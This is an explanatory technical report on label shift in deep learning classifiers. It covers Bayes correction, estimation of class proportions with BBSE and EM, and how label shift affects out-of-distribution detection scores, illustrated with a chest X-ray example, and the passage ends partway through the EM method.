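# Label shift in deep learning and its effect on detecting out-of-distribution inputs

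## What are label shift and out-of-distribution detection?

Label shift is a change in how common each class is between a classifier's training data and the data it is used on, while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. During a pneumonia outbreak, for example, a clinic sees more pneumonia patients, but their chest X-rays look much the same as those of earlier pneumonia patients. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging inputs unlike anything in the training data, chiefly inputs from classes missing from that data, so that a person or a fallback procedure can handle them.

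Developers often assume that training, testing and operational data all come from a single distribution, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls the closed-world assumption. Label shift and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection both start from the failure of this assumption, because in practice the source (the data behind the model) and the target (the data in deployment) differ. The two are also linked because many OOD detectors use the classifier's outputs, which reflect the class proportions of the source.

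In an invented example, a hospital trains a deep network to classify chest X-rays as healthy or pneumonia. Of the training X-rays, 90% show healthy lungs and 10% show pneumonia. On new X-rays from the same source, the network correctly classifies 95% of the healthy cases and 80% of the pneumonia cases. Out of 1,000 X-rays, it therefore correctly classifies 855 of the 900 healthy ones and 80 of the 100 with pneumonia. It labels 125 X-rays as pneumonia, 45 of them wrongly.

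### From an image to a probability

A deep classifier passes an image x through many layers of arithmetic and ends with one number per class, the logits ℓ_1, …, ℓ_K. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

p(y | x) = exp(ℓ_y) / Σ_k exp(ℓ_k)

If a network gives a chest X-ray logits of 2 for healthy and 0 for pneumonia, the probabilities are about 88% and 12%, so it predicts healthy.

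Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p(y | x) over the training examples, with y the correct class. That loss is lowest when the softmax outputs equal the true frequencies of the classes among inputs like x, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) treats such a classifier as an approximation of the class posteriors. By Bayes' rule the posterior is p(x | y) p(y) / p(x), and p(y) here is the share of class y in the training data. Taking logarithms, Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, arrive at the form of a trained logit:

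ℓ_y(x) ≈ log p(x | y) + log p(y) + C(x)

The first term is the evidence in the image and the second is the class's share of the training data. The third is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. Softmax probabilities therefore "entangle likelihoods with learned class priors", as Akhavan Attar and colleagues put it.

Suppose a chest X-ray has features that are nine times as likely among pneumonia patients as among healthy people. Healthy X-rays were nine times as common in training, so the two factors cancel and the network should give pneumonia a probability of 50%. If the hospital had trained the network on equal numbers of each class, it should give 90% for the same X-ray. The network's probability is right for a population that resembles its training set, but needs correcting for a different one.

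The decomposition is an approximation, and its second term may not match the class counts exactly. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that a network of limited capacity learns an effective prior that is better estimated from the model's predictions than from the class frequencies. If so, the X-ray network's learned prior for pneumonia would be somewhat above or below 10%.

### Label shift and covariate shift

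Any joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y) p(x | y) = p(x) p(y | x)

Both equations always hold. The two standard kinds of shift differ in which factor stays fixed when the source distribution p gives way to a target distribution q. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, define them so:

- Label shift: q(x, y) = q(y) p(x | y). The class proportions change and the inputs within each class keep their distribution.
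- Covariate shift: q(x, y) = q(x) p(y | x). The mix of inputs changes and the relation of input to label stays.

Label shift is also called prior probability shift or target shift (*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, 2026), and medical writers call it prevalence shift.

Which assumption suits a problem depends largely on the direction of causation. Lipton and colleagues, following Schölkopf and co-authors, note that covariate shift fits problems where we predict effects from causes, and label shift fits problems where we predict causes from effects. For example, pneumonia causes the cloudy patches on a chest X-ray. An outbreak makes pneumonia more common but doesn't change how it appears on the X-ray, so p(x | y) stays the same. In contrast, a model that predicts future lung disease from age and smoking history predicts an effect from its causes. If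 the clinic's patients grow older, p(x) changes, but the risk for a smoker of a given age may well stay the same.

In an example from Lipton and colleagues, the only input is whether the patient coughs. A cough is normally weak evidence of pneumonia, but in an epidemic the probability of pneumonia given a cough can rise substantially. A method that holds p(y | x) fixed cannot account for this increase.

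The inputs alone don't show which assumption holds, because p(x) = Σ_y p(y) p(x | y), so a change in class proportions generally changes the distribution of inputs too. In the scenario that opens the same paper, a pneumonia predictor trained in August on data with 0.1% positives is classifying 5% of patients as positive by January. Since the model has not changed, the jump shows only that the inputs have. Without any assumption, the problem cannot be solved. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an example in which every cat becomes a "dog" and every dog a "cat" while the pictures stay the same, so unlabelled data could not reveal the swap.

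The textbook also notes that both assumptions can hold at once when the input determines the label. If every film could belong to only one class, p(y | x) would always be 0 or 1, and changing the class proportions would not affect it. Label shift therefore changes p(y | x) only for ambiguous films. In a third kind of shift, concept shift, the meaning of the labels changes, as when doctors revise the criteria for a diagnosis.

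Lipton and colleagues regard the assumption of pure label shift as strong but reasonable for diagnosis. It can fail, since an outbreak of a different microbe might leave different marks on the lungs, and a new scanner would change the films of both classes. Label shift also occurs outside epidemics. Developers commonly train vision systems on equal numbers of images per class, but classes are rarely equally common in the world, so label shift is usually present from the first day of use.

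The importance weight w(y) = q(y)/p(y) measures the size of the shift for each class. If pneumonia goes from 10% of films to 30%, its weight is 3 and the weight of healthy films is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Every class in the target must also occur in the source, because a disease with no training films has p(y) = 0 and its weight is undefined.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

The network's softmax has two entries that sum to one, so it classifies an X-ray of a disease outside its training labels as either healthy or pneumonia, possibly with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to flag such an X-ray before the network misclassifies it. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) defines the task as determining when the true label lies outside the set of training labels. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for the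 European market that is shown a Chinese sign.

Papers differ on whether an input with a familiar class but an altered appearance, such as a blurred X-ray showing pneumonia, is out-of-distribution (OOD). *COOkeD* (2025) counts such inputs as in-distribution (ID) because the classifier ought to handle them, while *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) includes corrupted images among the OOD inputs. From here on, OOD inputs are those from classes absent from the training data, unless the text says otherwise.

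A detector computes an OOD score S(x), higher for inputs that seem less familiar, and flags the input when the score reaches a threshold τ. Three scores need nothing beyond the logits. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write them with signs that make high values suspicious:

- Maximum softmax: S(x) = −max_y p(y | x)
- Maximum logit: S(x) = −max_y ℓ_y
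- Energy: S(x) = −T log Σ_y exp(ℓ_y / T), where T is an adjustable constant, the temperature

The first two are based on the idea that an unfamiliar input should not produce a strong response for any class. Energy combines all the logits, but the negative energy stays close to the largest one, exceeding it by at most T log K. For two classes and T = 1, this bound is 0.69.

A small calculation shows the difference between the scores. Suppose one film has logits of 5 and 1, and another has 15 and 11. The gap is 4 in both cases, so both films get a top softmax probability of 98.2%. Their maximum logits are 5 and 15, and their energies are about −5.02 and −15.02. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits and discards their overall level, which the maximum logit and energy retain. Akhavan Attar and colleagues show a real pair of this kind from CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs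 in 100 classes. The network classified the first image correctly with a confidence of 1.0. It misclassified the second with a confidence of 0.998, ranking the true class 27th. The images' negative energies were 32.49 and 14.08.

Energy also has theoretical support. Akhavan Attar and colleagues prove that it equals, up to scale and a constant, the negative logarithm of the input density implied by the network. But they construct that density from the logits, and ordinary training does not fit it to the data, because adding the same number to every logit of an image changes its energy but not the cross-entropy loss. The theorem therefore does not establish how well energy tracks real unfamiliarity, and experimental results are mixed. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025), maximum softmax missed the fewest OOD inputs on the ResNet-50d network, energy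 on MobileNetV3, and maximum logit on Swin Transformer.

### Thresholds and measures

A detector can err by flagging an ID input, which is a false alarm, or by accepting an OOD input, which is a missed detection. Raising τ reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. Designers seldom know what unfamiliar inputs will turn up, so they usually set τ using only ID data. They score a validation set that the network did not train on and set τ so that 95% of it passes. The hospital would take 1,000 validation films, 900 healthy and 100 with pneumonia, and set τ so that 50 of them score above it. That fixes the false-alarm rate at 5% for this mixture of classes, though not necessarily for each class within it.

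It does not control how many OOD inputs are mistaken for ID ones. *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two bell curves, an ID one centred on 0 and a narrower OOD one centred on 2. The conventional cut-off, 1.96, accepts nearly half of the OOD points. A cut-off of 1.35 would classify 91% of the ID points and 90% of the OOD points correctly, but choosing it requires some knowledge of the OOD curve.

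Two measures summarise a detector's performance on inputs already known to be ID or OOD. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the detector scores a random OOD input as more unfamiliar than a random ID input. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

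The meaning of FPR95, short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", depends on which inputs count as the positives. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts ID inputs as the positives, so FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of the ID ones. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) counts OOD inputs as the positives, so FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. AUROC is the same under both conventions but FPR95 is not, so a reader comparing FPR95 figures across papers has to check which convention each one uses. This report always uses the first.

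*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports an average FPR95 of 66.5% for maximum softmax over a range of image models and OOD sets, and above 60% for maximum logit and energy. If 20 of 1,000 films in the X-ray clinic show an unseen disease, a detector with an FPR95 of 66.5% passes about 13 of them and catches 7. It also raises 49 false alarms on the other 980 films. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 reflects this imbalance, because both ignore the relative number of ID and OOD inputs.

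Paplhám and colleagues note that, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible trade-off between the two errors comes from scoring each input x by the ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), the density of OOD inputs at x divided by that of ID inputs. The denominator is a mixture of the known classes in their current proportions, so label shift affects even the ideal detector.

### Two meanings of "label shift"

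Some OOD papers instead use "label shift" to mean the arrival of new classes. Zhang and colleagues assume that the OOD inputs share no labels with the training data, "which is often referred to as label shift". *Text Meets Topology* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) creates "thematically-guided label shifts" by withholding between 10% and 40% of the classes from training and presenting them as OOD.

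Label shift can be confused with the arrival of a new class because a new class also changes the distribution of labels, as its probability rises from zero. *COOkeD* defines "semantic shift" as a change in p(y) to the point where classes unseen in training appear. When only the proportions of known classes change, reweighting the network's probabilities can help, because every input still has a correct answer among the outputs. But no reweighting of "healthy" and "pneumonia" gives the right diagnosis for a patient whose disease was not in the training data. Jaziri and colleagues distinguish semantic shift from label shift, and Guarrera and colleagues use "label shift" in the sense of Lipton and colleagues. This report also uses that sense, in which label shift concerns only the known classes. When their proportions change and a new class also arrives, the shift is called open-set label shift.

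The X-ray network may face any of these changes. In a winter outbreak, the share of pneumonia films rises while the films within each class look the same as before, which is label shift. Alternatively, a lung disease absent from training may reach the clinic while healthy and pneumonia films stay at a ratio of nine to one. If the new disease accounts for 10% of films, the share of films from known classes, written ρ, is 0.9. Both changes may also happen in the same month.

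Label shift and out-of-distribution inputs can look identical from the network's predictions alone. In the source data, the network labels 12.5% of chest X-rays as pneumonia. If an outbreak doubles the true rate of pneumonia to 20%, the network labels 20% as pneumonia. It also labels 20% as pneumonia if there is no extra pneumonia but 10% of the X-rays show a new disease, and the network mistakes seven in eight of those for pneumonia.

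## What does label shift do to a classifier's predictions?

Suppose an outbreak changes the clinic's mix from 90% healthy and 10% pneumonia to half of each, with no new disease. The network still classifies 95% of the healthy X-rays and 80% of the pneumonia X-rays correctly, because the X-rays within each class look the same as before. But out of 1,000 X-rays, it now gets 475 of 500 healthy ones and 400 of 500 pneumonia ones right, so its overall accuracy falls from 93.5% to 87.5%.

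### What stays the same and what changes

Lipton and colleagues prove that label shift doesn't affect a classifier's recall for a class, which is the share of that class it labels correctly. A fixed classifier's prediction ŷ depends on the true class y only through the input x, so if p(x | y) stays the same, p(ŷ | y) does too. The rate of each kind of mistake within a class also stays the same, so the network still labels 5% of healthy patients ill and 20% of pneumonia patients healthy.

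Accuracy is the average of the recalls, weighted by the class proportions in the target:

accuracy = Σ_y q(y) · recall(y)

A classifier's overall accuracy falls when the classes it often misclassifies become more common, and rises when they become rarer. Error rates can differ widely between classes. In *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020) tested a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its average error was about 24%, but its error on some classes was as high as 80%.

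Label shift also changes how much a user can trust a given prediction. The table shows the X-ray network's results at three pneumonia rates, with the recall for each class held fixed.

| Share of pneumonia | Accuracy | Pneumonia predictions that are right | Healthy predictions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.9% | 13.9% | 99.8% |
| 10% (source) | 93.5% | 64.0% | 97.7% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 94.1% | 82.6% |

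Accuracy is highest in the first row, yet six out of seven pneumonia predictions there are wrong, because the network misclassifies about 50 healthy patients as having pneumonia and correctly identifies only 8 patients who have it. In the last row, nearly all pneumonia predictions are right, but more than one in six patients predicted to be healthy have pneumonia.

Real diagnostic systems have the same problem. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of commercial systems that detect bleeding in brain scans. The systems flagged 89.9% of scans with a bleed and cleared 95.1% of scans without one. At those rates, a flagged scan has a bleed 95% of the time if half of all scans do, but only 49% of the time if one scan in twenty does. *The evaluation crisis in artificial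 intelligence‐driven computational biology* therefore recommends recomputing such figures for the place where a model will be used.

Label shift also worsens calibration, the agreement between a model's probabilities and the observed frequencies. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) points out that calibration error is defined relative to a data distribution. A network can therefore be well calibrated on the source and badly calibrated on the target without any change to its weights.

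Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effects of label shift on 30 medical image tasks, including X-rays, MRI scans and microscope images. They resampled held-out images to make the most common class between one and ten times as common as the rarest. Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance. Accuracy differed from its value on a balanced test set by up to 18 percentage points. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, differed by up to 46 points. Of 53 publications that used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibrating the model.

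### Correcting the probabilities with Bayes' rule

If the new class proportions are known, the probabilities can be corrected without retraining. If a well-calibrated network gives each of 100 source X-rays a 30% probability of pneumonia, about 30 of them show pneumonia and 70 are healthy. In the 50/50 target, pneumonia X-rays are five times as common as before and healthy ones 5/9 as common. The 30 pneumonia X-rays therefore become 150 and the 70 healthy ones become about 39, so the correct probability is 150/189, or about 79%.

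The general formula follows from Bayes' rule. Write p for the source and q for the target, as before. Under label shift, p(x | y) is the same in both, so:

p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y) = q(y | x) q(x) / q(y)

Solving for the target probability gives:

q(y | x) = p(y | x) · [q(y) / p(y)] · [p(x) / q(x)]

The first bracket is the importance weight w(y). The second is the same for every class, so it disappears when we rescale the probabilities to sum to one:

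q(y | x) = w(y) p(y | x) / Σ_k w(k) p(k | x)

The correction adds log w(y) to the network's logit for class y. For the 50/50 clinic, it adds 1.61 to the pneumonia logit and subtracts 0.59 from the healthy one. With only two classes, odds are easier to work with. The odds of pneumonia in the population rise from 1:9 to 1:1, so the correction multiplies the predicted odds of pneumonia for every X-ray by nine.

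This also moves the best decision boundary. Before the outbreak, the network should predict pneumonia when its probability exceeds 50%. In the 50/50 clinic, an uncorrected probability of 10% corresponds to even odds, so the cut-off drops to 10%. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* expresses this using the likelihood ratio, p(x | pneumonia) / p(x | healthy), which doesn't depend on the class proportions. The shift only changes the value this ratio must exceed for the network to predict pneumonia, here from 9 to 1. The cut-off also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a pneumonia case is four times as bad as treating a healthy patient, the original cut-off of 9 becomes 2.25.

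Label shift alone leaves the recall for each class unchanged, but moving the classifier's decision boundary changes it. Suppose the new boundary raises recall for pneumonia from 80% to 92% and lowers recall for healthy X-rays from 95% to 88%. Accuracy in the 50/50 clinic rises from 87.5% to 90%. On the original mix it would fall from 93.5% to 88.4%, so the hospital should restore the old boundary when the outbreak ends.

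A cut-off tuned on one population can fail badly on another. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside alarm whose cut-off of 0.72 gave an F1 score of only 0.078 out of 1 on a new group of patients. The model's probabilities were still calibrated and still separated the patients well, but almost no probabilities reached 0.72.

### How well the correction works

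*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* compares the correction with retraining the network on data sampled in the new class proportions, which were known in every experiment. The experiments used long-tailed and balanced versions of datasets including CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Places365, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. In a long-tailed dataset, a few classes have many images and most have few.

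| Training data → test data | Accuracy with no correction | With Bayes correction | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed → balanced | 31.7% | 34.1% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-100, balanced → long-tailed | 63.8% | 69.1% | 67.3% |
| Places365, long-tailed → balanced | 25.1% | 33.0% | 25.0% |
| ImageNet, long-tailed → balanced | 34.3% | 37.3% | 30.0% |

The correction outperformed retraining every time, though each retraining result comes from a single run. Retraining probably did poorly on long-tailed data because the model overfit. The rarest class in the CIFAR-100 training set had four images, and balanced sampling draws from those four as often as from the hundreds in the largest class, so it repeats each of the four many times.

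Accuracy also depends on the choice of source proportions, p(y). The figures above use the network's average prediction on its training set. With class counts instead, accuracy on Places365 reached only 28.0%. This fits the suggestion in *Prior2Posterior* that a network's effective prior can differ from the class frequencies.

All of those shifts were artificial. *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration* (Sherif, Elsayed and Deif, 2026) used a dataset whose official split already contained a label shift. A malignant nodule was present in 26.1% of the 3,354 development patients and 47.8% of the 739 test patients. Expected calibration error groups predictions by their probability and averages the gap between probability and observed frequency. The correction lowered this error on the test patients from 0.039 to 0.024.

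The error on the development patients had been 0.006, so the correction closed a little under half of the gap. The two groups may also have differed in ways other than the share of malignant nodules. The result is somewhat optimistic because Sherif and colleagues took the 47.8% from the test labels, whereas a hospital would have to estimate it from unlabelled scans or medical records.

Godau and colleagues recalibrated their networks using the importance weights, which kept calibration error close to zero at every level of imbalance they tried. On two-class tasks, recalibration also cut the error rate by an average of 25% compared with the uncorrected networks. Calibration stayed good when they added small random errors to the class proportions, so a rough estimate of those proportions may be enough.

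### When the correction goes wrong

The correction assumes that the network's probabilities were right for the source. Suppose the network gives an X-ray a 5% probability of pneumonia, when 12% of such X-rays in the source actually show it. Before the outbreak this error is harmless, because either number leads to a prediction of healthy. In the 50/50 clinic, the correction turns 5% into 32% and 12% into 55%, so the network predicts healthy when it should predict pneumonia.

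Errors in predicted probabilities near 0 or 1 distort the corrected prediction most, because the correction multiplies the odds. An error of one percentage point changes the odds by about 4% when the probability is 50%, but by about 21% when it is 5%. Rare diseases mostly get low probabilities, so correcting for an outbreak of a rare disease relies most on the network's least reliable probabilities.

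The usual remedy for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant, chosen on validation data. It can reduce a network's overconfidence, but it can't replace the Bayes correction. Two classes with equal logits stay equal after the division, whereas correcting for label shift requires changing one relative to the other. Godau and colleagues found temperature scaling insufficient for this reason, and added a separate constant for each class.

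Per-class constants can also help before the correction, by removing a network's systematic bias towards some classes. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) notes that in an earlier comparison, plain temperature scaling had a slightly better expected calibration error than a method with per-class constants. But according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, temperature scaling prepares a network poorly for label shift, possibly because it leaves such biases in place. A low expected calibration error therefore doesn't guarantee that the correction will work. The extra constants can also overfit the validation set, and they often lowered the final accuracy of networks trained on long-tailed data.

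*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning* tested how much miscalibration its version of the correction could tolerate. The correction outperformed the competing methods when expected calibration error was below 0.10. At about 0.20 it did worse than a method that uses the classifier's error rates instead of its probabilities, and above 0.25 it also did worse than adding synthetic examples of the rare class during training. These thresholds may not carry over to image networks, because the experiments used small networks on tabular data. The correction also estimated the class proportions from its own predictions, which compounds any error.

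The other assumption is that p(x | y) stays the same. The same paper added random noise to the inputs within each class of a mammography dataset while also changing the class proportions. Small amounts of noise lowered the F1 score by less than 5%, but larger amounts lowered it from 0.82 to 0.61 and eventually to below 0.35.

A broad class can break this assumption when its mix of subtypes changes. "Brain bleed", for example, covers several types of bleeding. In the studies that Alhasan and colleagues pooled, research systems caught 91% of bleeds within the brain tissue but only 75% of epidural bleeds, which lie between the skull and the brain's outer membrane. If epidural bleeds become a larger share of all bleeds, recall for the whole class falls, even though each type looks the same as before. Alhasan and colleagues also report that recall was 7–8% lower in clinical use than on benchmarks,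 a drop that label shift alone can't explain.

Applying the correction to covariate shift can make good predictions worse. For example, as the clinic's patients grow older, more of them develop lung disease, but the model that predicts the disease from age and smoking history still gives each patient the correct probability. Those probabilities already account for age, so reweighting them would count its effect twice. If the share of patients with the disease had risen from 10% to 50%, reweighting would raise a correct prediction of 30% to 79%.

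### Training for many possible proportions

A developer may be unable to learn the target proportions, or may need one model for many places. A car's camera, for instance, records different mixes of pedestrians and vehicles as the car crosses a city. Before deployment, the developer can use distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst case within a set of possible distributions. Zhang and colleagues applied it to label shift in 2020.

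Ordinary training minimises a weighted average of the losses for each class, with the source proportions p(y) as weights. Zhang and colleagues replaced those weights with the most damaging proportions π within a certain distance of p:

min_θ max_π Σ_y π(y) L_y(θ), subject to KL(π, p) ≤ r

θ stands for the network's weights and L_y for its average loss on class y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is zero when they are identical. The allowed proportions form a "KL ball" of radius r around p. A radius of zero gives ordinary training, and an infinite radius means training for the worst class alone. For the X-ray clinic, a radius of 0.1 would cover pneumonia shares up to a little over a quarter, but not the 50/50 outbreak.

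Their algorithm, AdvShift, alternates between two steps. It first updates the network on a batch of images, weighting each image's loss by π(y)/p(y). It then raises π for the classes with high losses and, if π has left the ball, pulls it back towards p. Zhang and colleagues also capped each class's loss and kept π away from zero, because training was otherwise unstable.

They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet ten times with each method. They measured each trained network's error on every class of the validation set, then searched for the class proportions, within a given KL distance, that maximized its overall error. AdvShift lowered this worst-case error by about 2.5 percentage points compared with ordinary training. The reduction was about 8 points on the training images, so much of the benefit didn't carry over to new images. The best radius was 0.1, and training became increasingly unstable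 with larger ones.

AdvShift also beat balanced training and an earlier method that targeted the worst class. Training from the start on a fixed set of difficult class proportions didn't improve results on the hard classes and made results on the easy ones significantly worse. The test was severe because, even at a KL distance of 1, the worst-case proportions put most of their weight on a few hard classes, a mix that would be rare in real deployments.

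The experiment showed that robust training was feasible with 1,000 classes, where earlier methods had dealt with ten groups or fewer. But the gain was modest, and the comparison didn't include the Bayes correction. An operator who can estimate the target proportions can use that correction instead, which takes less computation and can be updated as the proportions change.

### Vision-language models with unknown training proportions

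The Bayes correction also requires the source proportions, which are unavailable for many pretrained models. CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI, learned to turn images and text into comparable lists of numbers, called embeddings, by training on a very large collection of images and captions. To classify a photograph, it compares the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the classes. CLIP may still favour some classes over others, but its training data had no fixed list of classes, so there are no class counts from which to calculate w(y).

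Two methods from 2026 try to correct for this using only unlabelled images. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning* (Han, Ye and colleagues, 2026) treats it as label shift and assumes that all classes were equally common in the source. Images arrive one at a time, and the method adjusts CLIP's probabilities using a running estimate of the class proportions. Early in the stream, it relies mostly on a preset guess. Han and colleagues tested the method on 14 datasets, averaging over five random orders of the images. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy by 2.1 to 2.6 percentage points across five versions of CLIP. On the other 13 datasets, the average gain was 2.5 points for a version built on ResNet-50 and 1.3 points for the stronger ViT-B/16.

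Seol, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models*, average CLIP's predictions over a set of unlabelled target images, giving more weight to confident predictions. They then subtract the logarithm of each class's average from its logit, which makes CLIP less likely to predict the classes it predicts often. In a separate step, they shift the image embeddings to remove features common to groups of similar images.

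On ten datasets, the class correction alone raised the average accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 64.6% to 68.4%. Shifting the embeddings alone gave 67.0%, and doing both gave 68.7%. Some of the gain may come from other parts of Seol and colleagues' method, which also uses prompts written for each dataset and averages each image with its mirror image. The 64.6% matches a figure they took from an earlier paper.

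Both methods make frequently predicted classes less likely, which is the opposite of the Bayes correction. When all classes are equally common in the source data, Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the class's share of the target data, so common classes become more likely. Han and colleagues do this while estimating the shares, but their final adjustment divides by them. Dividing makes sense if the target is balanced, because an excess of one class among the predictions then reflects CLIP's bias. ImageNet's validation set has equal numbers of every class, so any gain there comes from removing bias, not from adapting to a new mix of classes.

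Dividing by the class shares could do harm when the target really is skewed. Suppose that 90% of the images show cats and 10% show dogs, and that CLIP has no bias towards either. For an image that fits both classes equally well, Bayes' rule gives a 90% probability of a cat, but dividing by the class shares gives 10%. A large share of cat predictions could mean either that CLIP favours cats or that the target contains many of them, and an operator needs some labelled images or outside knowledge of the class proportions to tell which.

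## How can new class proportions be estimated without labels?

An operator with labelled source data can often estimate the new class proportions from unlabelled inputs alone. Counting the network's predictions can give the wrong proportions, because the network makes errors. In the 50/50 outbreak, the X-ray network labels 42.5% of films as pneumonia, because it catches 80% of pneumonia cases and mislabels 5% of healthy patients. If only 1% of patients had pneumonia, it would still label 5.75% of films as pneumonia.

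Two main methods correct the count. One works backwards from the network's known error rates, and the other looks for the class proportions that best explain the network's predicted probabilities. Both assume label shift and that every target input belongs to a known class, so an unseen disease would distort the estimate.

### Working backwards from the error rates

Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), the method of Lipton and colleagues, relies on the fact that error rates within each class stay the same under label shift. If q is the true share of pneumonia in the target, the share of films that the X-ray network labels as pneumonia is:

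0.80q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.75q

The operator observes 42.5%, so q = (0.425 − 0.05)/0.75 = 50%.

With more classes, there is one such equation for each predicted class i:

q(ŷ = i) = Σ_j p(ŷ = i, y = j) w(j)

The left side is the share of target inputs that the network assigns to class i. The numbers p(ŷ = i, y = j) form the confusion matrix C, which the operator measures on labelled source data held out from training. The unknowns are the importance weights w(j). For the X-ray network the equations are:

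0.855 w(healthy) + 0.020 w(pneumonia) = 0.575

0.045 w(healthy) + 0.080 w(pneumonia) = 0.425

The solution is w(healthy) = 5/9 and w(pneumonia) = 5. Multiplying these by the source shares of 90% and 10% gives 50% for each class. In general, the estimate is ŵ = C⁻¹μ̂, where μ̂ lists the observed share of predictions in each class.

The network can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as C is invertible. With two classes, C is non-invertible only if the network predicts pneumonia equally often for healthy and sick patients, since its predictions then contain no information about the true proportions. With more classes, C is also non-invertible if the network's predictions don't distinguish between two of them, such as viral and bacterial pneumonia. An operator can then estimate their combined share but not the share of each. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging such classes. If the network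 never predicts a rare class, averaging its probabilities instead of counting its predicted labels may also make C invertible.

### How large the error is

Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error of the estimated weights satisfies:

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (A/σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

In this bound, n is the number of labelled source examples used to estimate the confusion matrix C, m is the number of target inputs, k is the number of classes and A is a constant. The smallest singular value of C, σ, measures how far the matrix is from being non-invertible. Quadrupling both n and m roughly halves the error. A larger shift increases ‖w‖, and σ is smaller when the network confuses classes.

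With 1,000 target films in the X-ray example, the estimated share of pneumonia has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. If the network caught only 60% of pneumonia cases and had a false-positive rate of 30%, the standard error would be 5.2 points, because the estimate divides by the difference between those two rates, which would be 0.30 instead of 0.75.

These figures are calculated as if the error rates were known exactly. If the hospital measures them on 1,000 source films, only 100 of which show pneumonia, the 80% recall has a standard error of 4 points. The total standard error of the estimated share then rises to about 3.4 points. With 500 source films of each class, it would be about 2.5 points. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend equal class sizes when a developer can choose which examples to label and doesn't know what the target data will look like.

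Small samples can also produce impossible estimates. If the network happens to label only 4% of films as pneumonia, the formula gives a share of −1.3%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero. A later variant, Regularized Learning under Label Shift (RLLS), requires positive weights and adds a penalty that pulls them towards 1, the value that represents no shift.

Epidemiologists published an earlier version of the method in 1966, for comparing screening tests. Lipton and colleagues learned of it after submitting their paper. Their contributions included the error bounds and the use of a neural network to reduce each image to a single prediction. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they compared BBSE with kernel mean matching, which compares the images themselves. The kernel method could handle only about 8,000 examples, and its error fell more slowly than BBSE's as the dataset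 grew.

### Finding the proportions that best explain the probabilities

BBSE treats an X-ray with a 51% predicted probability of pneumonia the same as one with 99%, while maximum likelihood estimation uses the probabilities themselves. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed the standard version of the maximum likelihood method in 2002.

Under label shift, the density of target inputs is:

q(x) = Σ_y q(y) p(x | y) = p(x) Σ_y w(y) p(y | x)

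The second step is Bayes' rule. Since p(x) doesn't depend on the weights, the most likely weights for target inputs x_1, …, x_m are those that maximise:

L(w) = Σ_i log Σ_y w(y) p(y | x_i)

The weights must be non-negative and satisfy Σ_y p(y) w(y) = 1. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* proves that this function is concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

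Saerens and co-authors maximised it by expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. It usually starts from the source proportions.

1. The E-step applies the Bayes correction to every input, with weights w(y) = q_t(y)/p(y) from the current estimate q_t of the proportions. This gives the corrected probabilities q_t(y | x_i).
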